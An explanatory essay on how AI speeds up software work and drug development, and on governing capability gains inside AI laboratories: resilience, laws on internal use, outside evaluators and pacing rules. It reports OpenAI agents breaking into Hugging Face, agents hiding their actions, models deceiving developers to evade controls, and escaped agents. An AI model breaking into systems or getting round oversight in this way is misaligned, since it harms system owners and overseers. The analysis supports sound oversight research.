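Adoption can be much faster when one team controls the software and can test it automatically. Anthropic bought Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes and memory leaks that the programming language Rust would help prevent, but Bun was about 535,000 lines of another language, Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it.

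Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, had it write a guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it might fail. When Sumner saw recurring mistakes, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

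The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The tests made this possible because they included more than a million separate checks and were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. They still missed some faults that the rewrite introduced. Sumner lists 19, which his team later fixed.

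Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code on June 17, about five weeks after Sumner accepted it into the main codebase. Sumner writes that startup became slightly faster but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and confirmed that it contained the Rust version. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable public release, which came on August 20.

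The 14 weeks from acceptance to that release were about nine times as long as the rewrite. If a rewrite by hand had taken a year and then needed the same 14 weeks, the project would have taken 463 days instead of 109. AI therefore made the rewriting 33 times as fast but the whole project only about four times as fast. The gain may be larger, because the team also added many new features during those 14 weeks. But Sumner says he would never have spent a year on the rewrite, so AI made an extra project possible more than it saved a year of work.

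Bun is close to the case where q is 0. Users had nothing to learn because the new version was supposed to behave like the old one, and the team could still read the code because Claude had kept its structure. Sumner didn't need a customer's or regulator's agreement to accept the new version. Few changes outside software depend so little on other people's decisions.

### What a drug trial has to wait for

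A more capable model could help find a cause of a disease, design a molecule that acts on it and predict whether the molecule is poisonous. It could also choose doses, find suitable patients and write the application for approval. But the drug would still have to go through trials. These usually test safety in a small group of people first, then look for a useful dose in a larger group, and finally compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

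Suppose the laboratory work for a drug takes four years, and the trials and approval take six. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, the total would fall from ten years to six. If the AI designed five generations of the drug at once, the company could skip the four weaker versions and test only the best, so the delay after discovery would still be six years. Even a process this slow doesn't always require people to absorb each step in order.

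Trials could also get smaller if AI designed better drugs. A common approximation for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

n = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the difference the drug makes, divided by how much patients normally vary (the standard deviation). If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients. If the drug works twice as well, each group needs only 100, and hospitals can recruit them sooner.

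Safety testing is harder to speed up. If n patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To rule out a side effect that harms more than one patient in 1,000, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well it works. Some effects also take years to appear. To show directly that a drug prevents heart attacks for five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years.

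Kapoor and colleagues argue that the analysis should start by identifying clinical trials as the bottleneck. They ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators could change their processes. A good simulation might replace some animal tests or rule out bad doses. Before regulators rely on it for more than that, they would have to check its predictions against real trials. This would take time at first but could shorten every later trial.

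Other changes to trials don't depend on simulation. If five companies each test a drug against a separate control group, they need ten groups of patients, but if they share one control group they need only six, which is 40% fewer patients when the groups are of equal size. Researchers can also check results partway through and drop drugs that are clearly failing. They can measure an early sign of success, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. This is faster but can mislead, because some drugs shrink tumours without prolonging life.

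The Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster trials can be when institutions change their approach. The first vaccines went from design to emergency authorization in less than a year, partly because companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another. The virus was also spreading quickly, so enough volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccines worked. A trial for a disease that develops slowly wouldn't have that advantage.

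Alexander expects AI to help with bureaucracy as well as science. AI could plausibly design better trials and draft the rules for them, but regulators, hospitals and patients would still have to accept those rules. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, allow developers to scale up experiments on people rapidly. Their concern is a strong reason not to give untested drugs to more people sooner, but it doesn't apply to a shared control group, which gives companies the same information while asking fewer patients to take a placebo.

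## Governing capability gains that stay inside a laboratory

Software maintainers could start preparing for Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic told them what it could do. If a laboratory keeps a better model for its own research and says nothing, nobody outside knows to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to rely mainly on resilience to harm, but most of the people who would have to provide that resilience work outside the laboratories. A rapid advance inside a laboratory would therefore test their policy as well as their forecast.

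### Defences where the harm happens

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. Someone who wants a persuasive email to an accountant may be selling software or trying to steal a password. They would rely mainly on defences at the receiving end, such as email filters that catch suspicious messages, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training. For biological weapons, they favour screening orders and restricting dangerous materials, which works whether or not the customer used AI.

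Resilience also depends on learning from failures. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to report harmful incidents and the law to protect employees who expose problems. They use computer security as an example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing patches. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers.

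Several independent safeguards can work well together even if each is weak. Suppose an attack has to get past three of them, and each stops 80% of attempts. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of attempts succeed. But if all three use the same AI model to recognize attacks, a trick that fools one may fool them all, in which case 20% succeed.

AI agents can also keep trying. A thousand attempts, each with a 0.8% chance of success, would produce about eight successes, so defenders have to notice the failed attempts before one succeeds. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack, the attacker has only about a 14% chance of succeeding first.

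The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. Governments could, for example, require licences or ban *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this brittle because it relies on a single barrier. A stolen model or a cheaper way to train one could break that barrier, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared other defences.

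### Preparing for a model nobody has seen

Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their reply to Thompson that an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before causing harm. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Defenders can find flaws in their own systems first, but only if their model is about as good as the attacker's. They can't practise defending against a capability they have never seen, and rules that take effect when a company releases a model don't help if the company never releases it.

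One reply is that a model in a laboratory still has to act on the world before it can hurt anyone. Even a superhuman hacker has to break into somebody's computer, and the owner can protect that computer. This is true of the final harm, but the research that leads to it gives the owner no warning, because training a better model doesn't involve attacking anyone. The owner may then face a far stronger attacker than the defences were built for.

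How much that matters depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up both attack and defence in computer security, although organizations can still be slow to protect themselves. A biological virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and inject every dose of vaccine. AI could therefore speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines and still leave defenders further behind.

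Outside defences are also weak against an insider who uses a secret model to gain power. Chan and colleagues worry that such a person could use the model to persuade key officials. A bank can require two people to approve a transfer, but no similar safeguard stops an executive from using a model's advice to win over a minister.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that outside defences had not stopped them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that known methods of *AI control*, which restrict and monitor agents whatever their aims, would have prevented the break-in. They concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This weakens their original argument that AI's risks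 arise mainly in deployment.

Kapoor and Narayanan also find something encouraging in these incidents, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If abilities improve steadily, small failures should come before large ones and give people time to respond. The incidents are good evidence about the agents of mid-2026, but an acceleration that fitted years of progress into months would leave little time between a small failure and a large one. Outsiders would also learn of the small failure only if the laboratory noticed it and told them.

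A different reply is that no laboratory stays ahead for long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power. If rivals had similar models, it would be harder for an insider at one company to dominate everyone else. Similar models would help less against agents that escape, though defenders could use them to investigate. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

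Four months is a short lead at today's pace, but at ten times that pace a laboratory would make 40 months' worth of progress in those four months. Outsiders can also compare only the models they know about. If a laboratory uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears four months after the release, everyone else has waited seven months. Withholding the model could make the wait longer, because some competitors rely on *distillation*, training their own models on the output of a better one, which they can't do without access to the better model.

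The most dependable defences work without knowledge of the attacker's model. A hospital that keeps offline backups and whose staff have practised working on paper can recover from an attack by a person, a public model or a secret model. These preparations also help against insiders and escaped agents, as long as the attack goes through a system that somebody can repair.

But hospitals and governments have to make these preparations beforehand, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They attribute this to the US government's difficulty with ordinary tasks such as passing laws, funding programs and coordinating agencies. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence. Some money has started to arrive. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes its initial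 work to protect against engineered pandemics and attacks on critical computer systems, and calls technical alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) "only one part of the puzzle".

General defences also have to be affordable, so somebody has to decide which dangers to prepare for first. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend identifying specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and investing in defences against each. Yet they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. If early evidence of the next such improvement stays inside a laboratory, outsiders are likely to underestimate it too.

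Recovery may also be impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases where nobody could do it. For the latter, it recommends investing immediately to reduce the number of ways an AI system could attack. Learning from incidents is central to resilience, but it works only if people survive the incident with enough control to apply the lesson.

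### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly than most laws. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

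But the company does the assessment itself and doesn't need anyone's approval to start using a model. It has to publish a detailed report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. If progress became ten times as fast, two and a half years of progress at today's pace could happen between two quarterly summaries.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is another weakness, because a software intelligence explosion would improve models without larger training runs. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were already below it.

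SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody could therefore go unreported, depending on how the company interprets these conditions.

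New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office to oversee them. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot". Reporting incidents quickly can help other organizations defend themselves, but it gives no warning of an acceleration in which nothing has yet gone wrong.

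It is less clear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market or put AI systems into service there, and putting a system into service can include supplying it for the company's own use. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four interpretations under which the Act would apply to internal deployment, then tests them against the Act's exceptions for research.

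These exceptions cover AI made and used solely for scientific research and development, and research on a model before its release. A company could argue that using an AI system to help design its successor is plainly research. A regulator could answer that a system thousands of staff use every day has been put into service, whatever they use it to produce. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of an internal model, and a broad exception would remove the Act's protection from that use.

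The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps a little. Companies that sign it agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, but their main report to regulators isn't due until they put the model on the market. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

### Outside evaluators and investigators

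AI companies have filled some of these gaps by voluntarily giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

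People with this access can learn about a model months before the public does. But redactions can remove the evidence outsiders need most, as they did in METR's assessment of Anthropic, and even a short delay matters if progress is very fast. An evaluator could publish a redacted report to protect trade secrets and give the full version to a government agency, so that the company would not decide what officials may know.

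The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't make Anthropic do anything, and its access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Congress could require outside checks. According to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), OpenAI has backed a provision of the proposed FRONTIER Act that would require independent verification.

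Singh also wants attention to what companies must do about the problems evaluators find. He objects to saying that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", because the phrase hides the company's responsibility for the conditions they worked in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour could end up building the company's defence for it. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident.

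Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give a laboratory a reason to contain its agents even if no regulator understood them, and it would apply whether or not the laboratory had released the model. But victims would have to trace the harm to the laboratory, and the damage from a catastrophe might exceed the laboratory's whole value, leaving it unable to pay in full.

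### Controls at the moment of release

The US government has acted much faster on releases than on internal use. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

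The withdrawal shows that a government can act within days of a release. Withdrawing a model does much less to control faster research inside a company, because stopping the company from selling the model doesn't necessarily stop it from using the model for research. A review can even increase the company's lead. During a 30-day review, a laboratory whose progress had doubled in speed would make as much progress as it used to make in two months, while most defenders still couldn't use the model. The delay is worthwhile if reviewers find a serious danger or warn the people who would have to defend against it.

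Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. How useful that authority would be against a feedback loop inside a company depends largely on whether "deployment" includes the company's own use of its models.

### Seeing, constraining and adapting

Chan and colleagues propose measures that would start earlier. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. The spending figures would help researchers estimate r, the number that shows whether progress would accelerate after full automation. Companies would also report incidents involving internal models and explain how they decide to use those models more widely.

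Independent evaluators could also test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as US nuclear inspectors do at power stations. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements only to companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. They acknowledge that small companies would face large costs if the threshold were too low, and that officials would learn about an acceleration only after it had started if it were too high.

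More information would not slow progress, so Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much a company's models can improve in a given period. Governments and data center operators could prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads without shutting down everything else. Companies could run some evaluations on networks without internet access. That would make it harder for agents to reach outsiders' computers, but would also cut them off from information they need for ordinary research.

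A government could misuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that it could use badly designed rules to slow every company except the one it favours. A delay could also postpone medical treatments and other benefits.

Chan and colleagues' proposals for adaptation are close to resilience, and include emergency plans, medical defences against biological attacks, and access to AI for citizens and for civil society groups that investigate its unlawful use. They want governments to prepare now and activate some measures as evidence emerges, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once progress accelerated. But officials would need to agree on when an intelligence explosion had begun, which Chan and colleagues admit is hard to define. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed over whether Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold.

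### Slowing down on purpose

Several laboratories have asked for a way to slow themselves down. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic proposed a mechanism developers could use if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories.

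The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't ask for a pause. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI says that acceleration may at some point be so great that the world needs to pace it.

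Competition is the obvious obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory thinks it can slow down alone. A company that stopped would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the public would still face the risks from those rivals' models. A binding rule could solve this problem within one country, though it might also protect the companies already in the lead.

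AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four tentative options, all of which cover internal models.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data and keep making models cheaper to run |
| Fixed shares of computing power | For example, at least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | The remaining share buys more research as total computing power grows |
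| Older models only | Companies may use a model for AI research only nine months after its training ends | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum | The estimates are subjective, and companies could put pressure on the assessors |

Fixed shares would cut research sharply at first. The example leaves 5% of computing power for improving capabilities, and the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. The resulting 10% is about a sixth of the share that Anthropic used for research and development in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. But if Anthropic's total computing power quadrupled every year, its research would return to the 2025 amount in about 16 months. Regulators would have to keep tightening the shares, and the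 AI Futures Project recommends measuring capabilities to know when.

The nine-month rule targets the feedback loop more directly. The last doublings in the 17-month calculation take only weeks, but under this rule each new model would have to wait nine months before doing any AI research. Companies would probably sell it in the meantime, so defenders would encounter it before it could help build its successor. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt rapid self-improvement have less reason to object, since they expect the rule to make little difference.

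A limit on risk could reward companies for using safer methods instead of treating all progress alike. But it would require an estimate of the risk, which nobody knows how to calculate reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates for AI catastrophe because there is no useful set of past cases or precise model to base them on.

The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit is about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the total chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months and 66% after three years. A longer slowdown would give people more time, but it would need a much stricter monthly limit to keep the total risk the same.

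None of these rules would bind companies in other countries. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. But the effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, and it would shrink as they became able to automate more of their own research.

### Where resilience and oversight conflict

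Resilience and oversight of internal use depend on each other in several ways. A report that a model has become much better at attacking water systems gives the operators of those systems a reason to pay for repairs before the model is on sale. An auditor inside an AI company could not protect those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor include early warning systems, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements among the measures they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be.

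They also acknowledge that open models, wide access for defenders and competition among regulators, all of which they would promote, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Laboratories and governments that fear losing control instead want fewer people to have the most dangerous models. Willison describes a letter supporting open-weight models that appeared shortly before Amodei signed the statement on pacing. Anthropic did not sign the letter. It responded by warning about misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models.

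Rules about internal use conflict much less with Kapoor and Narayanan's view than release restrictions do. They consider an intervention extraordinary if it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They object to release restrictions partly because the burden falls on the company that made a tool instead of the criminal who misused it. When a laboratory's own agents break into someone's computers, the laboratory is responsible. A law requiring it to contain those agents and report how fast its research is going would not stop outsiders from using a released model.

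Limits on the pace of research are harder to reconcile with resilience. They give defenders time but delay the models that defenders could use, and regulators may have to restrict open models that could replace the ones a laboratory had agreed not to build. If open models keep catching up with the leading laboratories' models within months, slowing those laboratories down can't replace securing hospitals, power grids and software.
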